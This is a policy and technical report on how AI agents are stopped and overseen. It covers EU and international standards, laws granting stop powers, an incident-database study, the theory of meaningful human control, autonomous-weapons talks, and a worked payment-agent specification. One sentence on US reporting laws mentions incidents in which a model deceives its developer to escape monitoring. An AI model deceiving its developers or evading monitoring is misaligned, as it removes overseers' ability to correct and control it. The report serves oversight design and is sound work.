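A European standard could supply some of the missing detail. Once the EU has formally recognised a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In early 2026 it had not yet reached public enquiry and its text was confidential, so Nannini and colleagues could describe only its scope. They reason that any standard implementing Article 14 for systems that take many steps on their own must address the gap in oversight this creates. Because they infer this from the law, the draft itself may contain neither a time limit nor a rule for transferring control. The European standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The Future Society, a policy organisation that Nannini and colleagues cite, expected that the standards would not fully address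 the risks from agents.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. Its scope includes observing the system's state, transferring control, the cost of a transfer, and how to react to uncertainty during a transfer. A company can use these topics to decide what to record, such as how long a handover takes and what the system does if the person who should take over does not respond. Because TS 8200 is a framework for AI systems in general, it is more useful for deciding what to specify than for setting a time limit in seconds.

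Researchers, officials and AI companies who met in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, which is useful because a system can have a working stop control but nobody monitoring it, or someone monitoring it who has no way to stop it. The principles are not binding, and the practices behind them vary in maturity.

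Sato (2026) proposes a more detailed design in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and this one has no standing as a standard. It expires on 5 March 2027, and according to its own notice, such documents should be cited only as work in progress. Sato claims that the draft supplies the technical specification Article 14 requires, but that claim gives no legal protection to a company that follows the draft.

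The design is still worth studying. Software outside the agent puts a session into a pending state when a policy requires human judgement, when the agent reports that it is unsure, or when some other preset condition occurs. While the request is pending, the agent cannot change the records and other objects the software governs. The software contacts a list of people in order, moving on if someone cannot be reached, until a person decides or the time runs out:

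```
normal --> pending --> decision received --> normal
              |
              v
           timeout --> normal, if the settings allow it
              |
              v
           nobody left to ask --> suspended or ended
```

The path from "timeout" back to "normal" could let an irreversible action go ahead because nobody answered, so a company that uses this design for payments should disable that path.

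Sato also describes a hypothetical purchasing manager who receives 47 approval requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the manager is spending under three seconds on each, down from 45. The software then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. This block would limit approval fatigue, but it adds to the reach time if the blocked person is the only one who can authorise an intervention. The owner should still be able to stop the system during the block.

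### Forty instruments and seven binding requirements

Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements on stopping in seven. He counted powers to order a stop, duties to carry one out, and duties to build in the ability to stop. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law and Vietnam's AI law. The other four provide for suspending a service, stopping a flow of content, ending a licence or ordering a company to cease a violation.

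The proportion depends on whether similar laws are counted separately. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem, and none of them imposes a duty to end a conversation. Counting them as one entry would raise the proportion from seven in 40 (about 18%) to seven in 28 (25%). The survey shows that general AI law rarely requires a stop, but it leaves out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, which may give someone the power to stop a self-driving car.

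Apart from the EU AI Act, the instruments with binding requirements are these:

| Instrument | Who acts | Trigger | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency may request an emergency shutdown; the recipient must comply unless it has good cause | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | None |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (January 2026) | The science minister may order a company to end or correct a violation | A breach found by investigation | None |
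| Vietnam, Law on AI (March 2026) | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; the state may require suspension | A serious incident | "Promptly" |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider must stop and remove content; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | "Promptly" for the provider |
| China, human-like AI measures (July 2026) | The provider must limit or stop the service; regulators may order it stopped | A major security threat; refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | None |
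| California, AI Transparency Act (August 2026) | The provider must end a customer's licence | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output | 96 hours |

The only time limit stated in hours applies to a missing content label. The older Korean law comes closest to providing for an emergency stop, but the minister may only recommend that companies adopt shutdown measures. A company could therefore receive a binding request to use a function it had no duty to build. The law also lets any central agency make the request, without naming one to take the lead. Korea's newer act funds research into how emergency shutdown might work.

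### American bills and reporting laws

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. The executive order of June 2026 creates no power to halt one, and the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September does not provide for it. California's law, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the authority that receives a report the power to interrupt the model.

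Perez, writing on 4 October 2026, describes three proposals that would have gone further but had not become law. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all the derivatives they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

California's PAUSE Act would have silenced a companion chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. In a few lines, the bill specified a trigger, a safe state, an owner and a restart rule. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so no outsider would have taken part in the decision.

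The federal AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined incident. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and a decision would follow within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system, so a company could get a quick review and still not know how to restart its system.

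### Developers' own frameworks

Perez claims that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks treats the ability to interrupt a running model as a design commitment. His evidence is clear for three of them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) provides for delaying development and deployment in some competitive situations. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) provides for withholding a model from release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) provides for halting further development at its highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. All three commitments concern what a company does before release, so a customer cannot learn from them how quickly anyone could stop a model already in use.

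The claim is harder to defend for Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022. Developers must describe how they would return to an earlier version and turn features off, including how long each change takes to reach all endpoints. Perez objects that this assumes the ability to stop exists but does not require anyone to build it. The text supports that reading, but a developer would struggle to document the time for a function that did not exist. The documented time also covers the last part of a reach time, and a company buying any AI service could ask its supplier for the same figure.

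A company may be able to stop its models even if its framework does not cover this. Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users in June, and in August OpenAI paused the internal work on its model Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls. These actions show that both companies could stop some activities, but do not oblige them to maintain that ability.

### What the incident study supports

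Perez took the cases for his incident study from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his categories. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently coded the other 1,400. They recorded what had stopped the system, whether a stop had been feasible, and, if one was missing, whether the gap was legal or technical. After he removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained:

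| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but the legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers carried out 209 of the 241 stops. An automatic cut-off inside the system accounted for only 32.

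The 80% of cases without a stop is not a failure rate for stop controls, because the database collects things that went wrong and is less likely to include a quiet, successful intervention. The coding rules also don't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. In one case, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case is coded as having no stop.

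In 80% of the retained incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez settled some disagreements by his own judgement and others by rules fixed in advance. He also checked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mostly for their difficulty, and changed the answer in five, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right.

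Many disputes were about companies that could have switched off their own system but had no duty to. Coders might disagree about whether such a stop was available or absent.

The finding that legal authority was missing in 506 of 632 cases depends heavily on one rule, which required coders to classify harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Many of them may deserve the legal label, since a duty to remove deepfakes can be more practical than software that prevents them all.

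The breakdown by kind of harm is more useful for a specification, although Perez did not plan it and treats it as exploratory. Authority was the missing element in 83% to 92% of cases of informational, societal and economic harm, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. For agentic systems, authority was missing in five cases and technology in 30. Of those 30, fifteen involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The figures are a good reason to test whether a stop control works before arguing about who may use it, but they are weak evidence about agents that send emails or pay invoices.

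### Sector limits or general duties

A single legal reach time for all AI systems would make little sense, because a driver may have ten seconds to take over a car, while a payments desk may have 20 minutes. Sector regulators know which harms are irreversible in their field and the consequences of an unnecessary stop. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is stopped, with each sector's rules setting the minimum. He would also limit compulsory delays before irreversible actions to cases where the potential harm justifies them.

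Under the 2026 amendment, the EU can limit particular AI Act duties where product-safety law protects people equally well. The comparison applies to each requirement separately, so a machinery rule with a strict stopping time could replace a weaker rule on stopping. But it should not replace the duty to appoint a competent overseer unless it contains an equivalent duty.

General duties are necessary because the companies that share control of an agent may belong to different sectors. A banking regulator, for example, may have no authority over the model provider or the cloud operator. Perez therefore wants everyone who controls a point where an agent can be halted to remain able to halt it, under a plan agreed before deployment. Without such a duty, an agent outside the regulated sectors, such as the one that pays suppliers, may have no stopping rule.

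General duties have a weakness too. If the law only requires each company to set its own limit, some will choose one they already meet. General duties and sector-specific limits work better together. A general law could require a company to state its reach time, show that it is shorter than the time available, and test it. Sector regulators could then set a maximum where they have enough evidence to choose one. Companies in other sectors would still have to justify their own figure, which an auditor could compare with the drill records.

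## What the literature on meaningful human control adds and disputes

A company can comply with Article 14 and still employ an overseer who approves whatever appears on the screen. Writers on meaningful human control have tried for more than a decade to define what is missing. They hold that people should keep the kind of control over an automated system that makes it fair to hold someone responsible for what it does. Their work suggests two useful tests for a specification: whether the system responds to the considerations that matter to people, and whether its conduct can be traced to a person who understood it. It offers much less guidance on deadlines, or on who prevails when two responsible people disagree.

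### From weapons to a general theory

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. Article 36 objected to treating human involvement alone as control. A person who presses the fire button whenever a computer displays a prompt, without understanding the situation, takes part in the attacks without controlling them.

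A 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre lists three components of meaningful human control: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful; and design, testing and training make their control effective. A missile could meet all three even if nobody can recall it after launch.

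Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added timing a year later. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. A reach-time target lets a tester measure whether an intervention is timely.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the most influential general account of meaningful human control. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an act if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. They extended this idea to systems of people and machines and proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they called tracking and tracing.

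### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this with a thermometer. The mercury moves when the temperature changes and stays still when only the humidity does, so it tracks temperature alone. More formally, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

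A company can test this with pairs of cases that differ in one respect. For the payments agent, the pairs might look like this:

| What differs between the two invoices | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The company has already paid one of them | Pay one, hold the other |
| One supplier is under investigation for fraud | Pay one, hold the other |
| One arrives in a different file format | Treat both alike |

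The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it does and its possible effects.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose it handles every pair in the table correctly, but only because a contractor adjusted it by trial and error. Neither the contractor nor anyone at the company understands why it holds some invoices, and nobody has accepted responsibility for its mistakes. The agent tracks the company's reasons, but its conduct can't be traced to a person who understands it.

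A simpler agent might do the reverse by paying every invoice on its due date. The finance director knows exactly how it works, including that it ignores fraud investigations, and accepts responsibility for using it. Tracing therefore succeeds, but tracking fails because the agent pays the supplier under investigation like any other.

The two conditions apply to the people and the machine together, so a person can supply the response that the machine lacks. If the director hears about the investigation at 16:30 and stops the payment before the bank collects at 17:00, the payment process has responded to the reason for stopping. If the director hears at 16:55 and needs ten minutes to act, the bank collects before the process can respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no time limit, but tracking that depends on a live intervention also requires a positive time margin.

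### Whose reasons count

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that the original framework leaves open which reasons of which people a system should track. They build on an answer by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who sort reasons by their distance from the action. Proximal reasons are close and narrow, such as the reason to brake for a particular pedestrian, while distal reasons are more remote and general, such as the plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still fail to track the driver's plan for the trip.

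This distinction helps a designer notice reasons that are easy to miss, but it doesn't rank them. When the sales director wants to keep a supplier and the finance director wants to avoid paying it twice, both have legitimate distal reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect such tensions. They recommend involving the people affected when defining what a system may do, and accept that moral disagreement will leave those boundaries blurred.

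Somebody still has to fill in the right-hand column of the invoice table. If the two directors would fill it in differently, a tester can't tell whether the agent has passed until the company decides whose answer counts. The philosophical work therefore gives good reasons for a disagreement procedure, but the company has to write the rule itself.

### Four properties and the fields they match

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could use. The group included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, who worked out four properties through repeated discussion and applied them to two imagined cases, an automated car and a hiring program. They match the fields of a specification only in part:

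| Property | Fields it supports | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral domain and stays within it | Trigger, permitted action | A measurable boundary, the reversible states |
| People and machines have compatible representations of the task and of each other | Trigger, part of the disagreement procedure | Who prevails once both sides have the same information |
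| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | Owner, permitted action, reach time | Hours of duty, a target in minutes |
| Machine actions have explicit links to people who know their responsibility | Owner, records of decisions | The default if nobody answers, the restart rule |

The first property extends the idea of an operational design domain, which in automated driving is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which a vehicle is designed to work. A *moral* operational design domain also covers what the system ought to do. For example, the payments agent could earn the company interest by paying small suppliers on the last permitted day, but the company might decide that the agent ought not to. Holding back a payment to earn interest would then be a trigger for human intervention, even though no software has failed.

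The second property concerns what people and machines assume about each other. A driver may believe the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, so neither steers. In hiring, an applicant, an employer and a program may each use a different definition of "teamwork". A shared definition prevents some disagreements, but an employer and an applicant who agree on the definition can still disagree about the result.

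The third property is the closest to a reach-time requirement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a rule from earlier work on shared control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have authority over, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. Ability includes having enough time to act. A car that alerts its driver at the last second limits the driver's ability to reach safety, and an employer who sees a program's assessments only after the selection has ended can't control the selection.

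If the payments alarm sounds at 16:55, the engineer has authority over the transfers but too little time to save them. By the rule above, the engineer shouldn't be held responsible for the loss. Whoever approved an alarm that can sound so late is a better candidate. A record of time margins therefore also helps show who can fairly be blamed, and helps keep the overseer out of the moral crumple zone.

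The fourth property requires that people who make a decision with moral consequences know at the time that they are responsible for it, and that an investigator can later trace any outcome to the decisions that led to it. This is difficult when many people and several machines contribute. Logging who set the payment limit and when, rather than only "agent paid invoice", gives an investigator somewhere to start.

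Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and they say deciding how much is enough requires close analysis of the particular case. An auditor therefore can't pass or fail a system on the properties alone. They add that people can have meaningful control over a system and still use it for bad ends, so control is only one part of ethical design.

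### What "timely" means for weapons

Writers on weapons have paid more attention to time, partly because of two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involving the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars.

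The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, describes a shorter window of ten seconds for operators to veto the computer's solution, though the two figures may measure different intervals. According to the inquiry, the army trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

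The crew had the duty, the authority and a working control, but not enough information to correct the computer in the time they had. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's identification signal, and the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. Waiting also carried a serious risk, because a real missile could have killed the crew. Faster reactions would not have helped, but better identification equipment or a direct link to headquarters would have shortened the part of the reach time spent understanding the situation.

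On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's later account, crews had by then put their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer and the machine had incompatible representations of "ready", which is a failure of the second property.

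Since then, official texts on autonomous weapons have used words such as "timely" and "appropriate" instead of numbers. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that no single level suits every situation. The word "judgment" also allows a commander to make the important decision before launch.

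The directive is more specific about what should happen when a weapon exceeds its limits. The weapon must complete an engagement within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The directive therefore supplies a trigger and a default, two fields that many civilian specifications lack, but the commander still has to choose the number of minutes.

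Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked for limits on the duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, together with effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, sorted the means of control into three kinds: limits on the weapon, control over the environment, and supervision by people who can intervene. The first two kinds can protect civilians even when nobody can react quickly.

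A duration limit can be calculated from how fast the situation may change. Suppose a commander has checked that no civilian vehicle is within 10 km of the area where a weapon will search for targets. A bus at 60 km/h can cover that distance in ten minutes. The check therefore supports only a search that ends within ten minutes of the check, including the weapon's flight to the area. A longer search needs a new check or somebody who can call the weapon off.

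### The UN text of 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's provisional draft dated 18 December, contains several entries that belong in a specification. It asks states to keep weapons under a responsible chain of command, to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to ensure that a weapon cannot change its mission significantly without human intervention.

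The draft also says that states should ensure people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" fit it with a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it automatically. Because of the "and/or", a state could provide only the automatic mechanism and still say that it had followed the clause. Suppose a weapon is set to destroy itself after 30 minutes, and its operator learns after five that civilians have entered the area. With a working deactivation control, the operator can act at once. With only the timer, the weapon stays active for another 25 minutes.

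The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN preparatory committee. Delegations had argued over how to word the references to control. In one UN transcript, Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another, Turkey stated for the record that these references do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Wording that both countries could accept leaves room for very different arrangements.

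The report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon covers weapons and other technology that, "operating together", can find, choose and lethally attack a target without an operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new phrase may be broader. In a network of sensors, analysis programs and launchers, the parts that find, confirm and attack a target can change from one attack to the next, so people can't always tell in advance which parts make up the weapon. An organisation that runs linked AI agents has the same difficulty when it lists what a stop must reach.

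The ICRC wanted more than the adopted elements. Its working paper for the group's last session (ICRC, 2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final report omitted some of the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty.

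States have not agreed to those negotiations. The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and 163 states had supported a call for negotiations the month before the conference. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. For now, there is no internationally binding time limit on human intervention in these weapons.

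### Control exercised in advance

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked during the UN talks whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. He also asked which circumstances should determine how much control they exercise and when. The same questions arise for AI agents that work too quickly for anyone to review each step.

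Baum and colleagues answer with what they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the person responsible writes a *normative agenda*, which sets out rules, constraints, values and when the agent should ask a human. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda for the next run.

Anticipatory oversight draws on Thomas Sheridan's five-step description of supervising automation: plan the task, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene, and learn from the result. Monitoring is the hardest step to keep up, because attention fades and continuous checking removes the benefit of automation. Anticipatory oversight therefore shifts effort to planning and teaching before the work, and to learning after it. The written agenda also replaces a conversation that human managers take for granted. A manager can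 ask an employee "do you see why this matters?" and correct a misunderstanding, but an AI agent may give a good answer without changing how it behaves.

Their main example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, including drafts, meetings and requests from journalists. It deals with dozens of messages an hour. If there were 40 and each took a minute to review, reviewing them all would take the leader 40 minutes of every hour. If the agent sent her only 5% of them, she would review two an hour.

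The saving means that everything else takes longer to detect. An agent that works day and night at this rate handles 6,720 messages between weekly inspections. If it misapplies a confidentiality rule once every 500 messages, it will have made about 13 disclosures before she looks, and she can't undo any of them. The agenda should therefore require her approval for messages about unpublished work and leave routine scheduling to the weekly inspection.

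Baum and colleagues regard the two modes of oversight as complements. The agenda's conditions for escalation are triggers, and somebody has to be available when they occur. Baum and colleagues also identify four places where the arrangement can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. For the correspondence agent, these failures might be a missing confidentiality rule, a rule encoded wrongly in the software, a correct rule that the agent breaks, and a breach that can't be seen in the logs, and each calls for a different person or repair.

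Their view of responsibility is more demanding than the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. The person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Sterz and colleagues' conditions, by contrast, concern an overseer's power, knowledge and self-control. The two positions are compatible if answering means explaining and putting things right, and if the person really had a chance to take precautions. An employee has no such chance if a manager orders them to use an agent without giving them access to its settings or the right to refuse.

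### Rubber stamps and claims that nobody can check

A person can satisfy a four-field specification without exercising any judgement, which is the strongest reason to doubt it. Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 payment requests, ten of them duplicates, and approves each within two seconds. The company has a named owner with authority, a working control and a fast response time, but the engineer has caught none of the duplicates. Adding more engineers who work the same way would improve the rota but would not reduce the losses.

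The legal scholar Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism in 2022, after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued from research on human judgement that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency may defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it.

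Green proposed shifting the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve that justification before the agency adopted the system. His evidence comes mostly from programs that advise officials on separate decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, so it applies very well to an approval queue but less directly to a button that stops a machine.

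A second objection is that people can control a system well without live intervention. Engineers control fuel injectors this way, and the research-group leader in Baum and colleagues' paper exercises some of her control this way, through her agenda. A specification that required a person with a stop button might encourage a company to hire a nominal overseer when a lower payment limit would protect its money better.

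Both objections are sound, but neither removes the need for names and times. If a company says that it controls an agent "through design", an outsider needs to know who chose the limits, what that person knew, and how quickly anyone could change them. Without these facts, the claim can't be distinguished from having no control. The fields can describe this kind of control too:

| Field | Live intervention | Control through design |
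|---|---|---|
| Owner | The engineer on duty | The person who approves the limits |
| Trigger | An alarm | Evidence that a limit is wrong |
| Reach time | From the alarm until transfers stop | From the evidence until every running copy obeys the new limit |
| Disagreement procedure | Who may overrule a suspension | Who may overrule a refusal to deploy |
| Test | An unannounced drill | Attempts to make the system cross the limit |

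The third row is easy to neglect. If a new payment limit takes a day to reach every copy of the agent, the company remains exposed for a day after it discovers a mistake in the original limit, however carefully it chose that limit. It may need a live stop for that day.

Drills with inserted faults would reveal that the engineer was approving without checking, because the engineer would have responded on time in every drill and caught none of the faults. Green's institutional review would need this kind of evidence.

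### Felt control and measured behaviour

Asking overseers whether they feel in control would be much less work than testing them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, examined how well such feelings match behaviour. They put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a car that partly steered itself. Each driver completed one manual trial and eight automated trials, each lasting about 100 seconds. In every automated trial, the car steered without warning towards a motorcyclist, whom it would have hit if the driver had not intervened.

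The researchers compared two ways of sharing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough to take over, and it begins to resume steering about a second after the driver lets go. After each trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how sufficient their control was, how responsible they felt, and how well they thought the car understood them. Most of the questions came from the four properties.

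Reaction times were 1.33 standard deviations longer under traded control than under shared control. The researchers detected a driver's first response differently in the two modes, so part of this gap may come from the measurement. Shared control also left more time before a possible collision and required less force. In a more tentative analysis, drivers also felt more in control with it.

Contrary to expectation, trials with slower reactions received higher ratings for sufficient control (slope 0.24, *p* = 0.01). George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction calls for a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. Complacency is another possible explanation, but it fits poorly with the finding that shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings.

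The researchers confirmed only one of the 15 links they had predicted between behaviour and perception. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when they and the automation pushed against each other less (slope −0.34, *p* = 0.001). But the car followed a fixed path and had no understanding of the drivers, so well-tuned steering can be enough to make a system feel cooperative.

If the 15 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one apparent link about 54% of the time at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54). A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 15 = 0.0033. The link between conflict and feeling understood remains significant at that threshold, but the surprising result for reaction time does not. The sample was also small and came mostly from one university, so the experiment may have missed some real links. George and colleagues present the experiment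 mainly as a method for others to use and caution that feeling in control doesn't show that a person has control.

The drivers rated their responsibility high in both modes. They had been instructed to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and they accepted that role even though the system sometimes made it hard to fulfil. An engineer could likewise report feeling responsible for a system whose suspend button doesn't work.

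The payments desk could use the method in its own drills. After each unannounced alarm, the engineer rates how much control they had before hearing the result. The tester then compares the rating with the time margin and whether the engineer found the fault. A high rating after a missed deadline means the engineer didn't know how little time there was, which the desk can correct with an on-screen countdown.

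## A complete specification worked through with numbers

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company lets an AI agent prepare supplier payments and release them to the bank. The agent finishes one batch each working day, at no fixed hour. Software holds the batch for 45 minutes before sending it, so the deadline for stopping a payment depends on when the agent finishes.

The batch size is realistic. Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing software, reports that its payment agent ran 14 batches in five weeks, with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. That is about 171 payments and $1.4 million a batch, so the invented company's batch has 170 payments worth €1.4 million, or about €8,200 each. Coupa's agent cannot send the money itself. A person or a separate system has to approve the release, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. ITWeb's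 *Keeping the human in the finance loop* reports that Microsoft's Payables Agent also prepares invoices for approval. The invented company has replaced that approval with the hold.

### When a sent payment can still come back

A payment passes through four states:

```
drafted --> queued (45-minute hold) --> sent to bank --> settled
```

The finance team can correct a draft or cancel a queued payment on its own. Once the bank has received the order, EU payment law generally prevents the customer from revoking it. The bank can still try to recall the payment, but its chances of success depend on whether the two banks have settled, meaning that the money has passed between them.

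The company pays by SEPA credit transfer, the standard bank transfer in euros. Under the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook* (2024), a recall sent before settlement cancels the payment. After settlement, the clearing system forwards the recall to the supplier's bank, which may refuse it if the supplier objects, does not answer or has too little money in the account. Only the paying bank can send a recall, and it can send only one for each payment.

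The procedure also depends on what went wrong, as the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) sets out:

| Error | Procedure | Deadline for asking | Who must agree after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or technical fault | Recall | 10 banking business days | The supplier's bank if it may debit the account by itself, otherwise the supplier |
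| Fraud | Recall | 13 months | The same |
| Wrong amount, wrong account or no stated reason | Request for recall | 13 months | The supplier |

In each case, the supplier's bank has 15 banking business days to answer. If the company asks about a duplicate on the last permitted day, it may not learn of a refusal until 25 banking business days, or five weeks, after the payment. The procedure also involves many manual interventions, according to *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025) from CFONB, the French banking standards body.

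Fraud cases suggest how much money might be recovered. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* covers 3,574 fraudulent US transfers in 2025, worth about $833 million. Banks froze 61% of the money, but frozen money has not necessarily reached the victim, so 61% is not a safe planning figure for fraud. An honest supplier who has received a duplicate payment is more likely to cooperate than a fraudster.

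Payment Expert (2026) describes a ten-second limit for executing instant transfers, which leaves no time to cancel one in the "sent" state. The paying bank must first offer to check that the supplier's name matches the account, but a duplicate payment passes that check because it goes to the right supplier. The company therefore treats "queued" as the last reversible state, whichever kind of transfer the agent uses.

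### The first draft

The company's project team fills in every field:

| Field | First draft |
|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | Finance lead on call; security lead on call if the finance lead does not answer within 12 minutes |
| Trigger | An alarm for a repeated invoice number or a supplier account changed in the past seven days |
| Permitted action | Suspend the batch in the agent's queue |
| Reversible states | Drafted, queued, and sent (through a bank recall) |
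| Safe state | No payment can leave the agent's queue |
| If the finance and security leads differ | Both must agree to suspend; the chief operating officer rules within 10 minutes if they do not |
| Default on silence | The batch goes to the bank when the hold ends |
| Restart rule | The finance lead releases the batch after correcting the fault |
| Reach time | At most 38 minutes from the alarm until the batch is suspended |

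The 38 minutes come from the reach-time budget. The alarm sounds five minutes into the hold, which leaves 40:

| Step | Planning value |
|---|---|
| Reach the owner | 12 minutes |
| Understand the alarm | 10 minutes |
| Decide | 5 minutes |
| Arbitrate | 10 minutes |
| Take effect | 1 minute |
| **Reach time** | **38 minutes** |
| **Time margin** | **2 minutes** |

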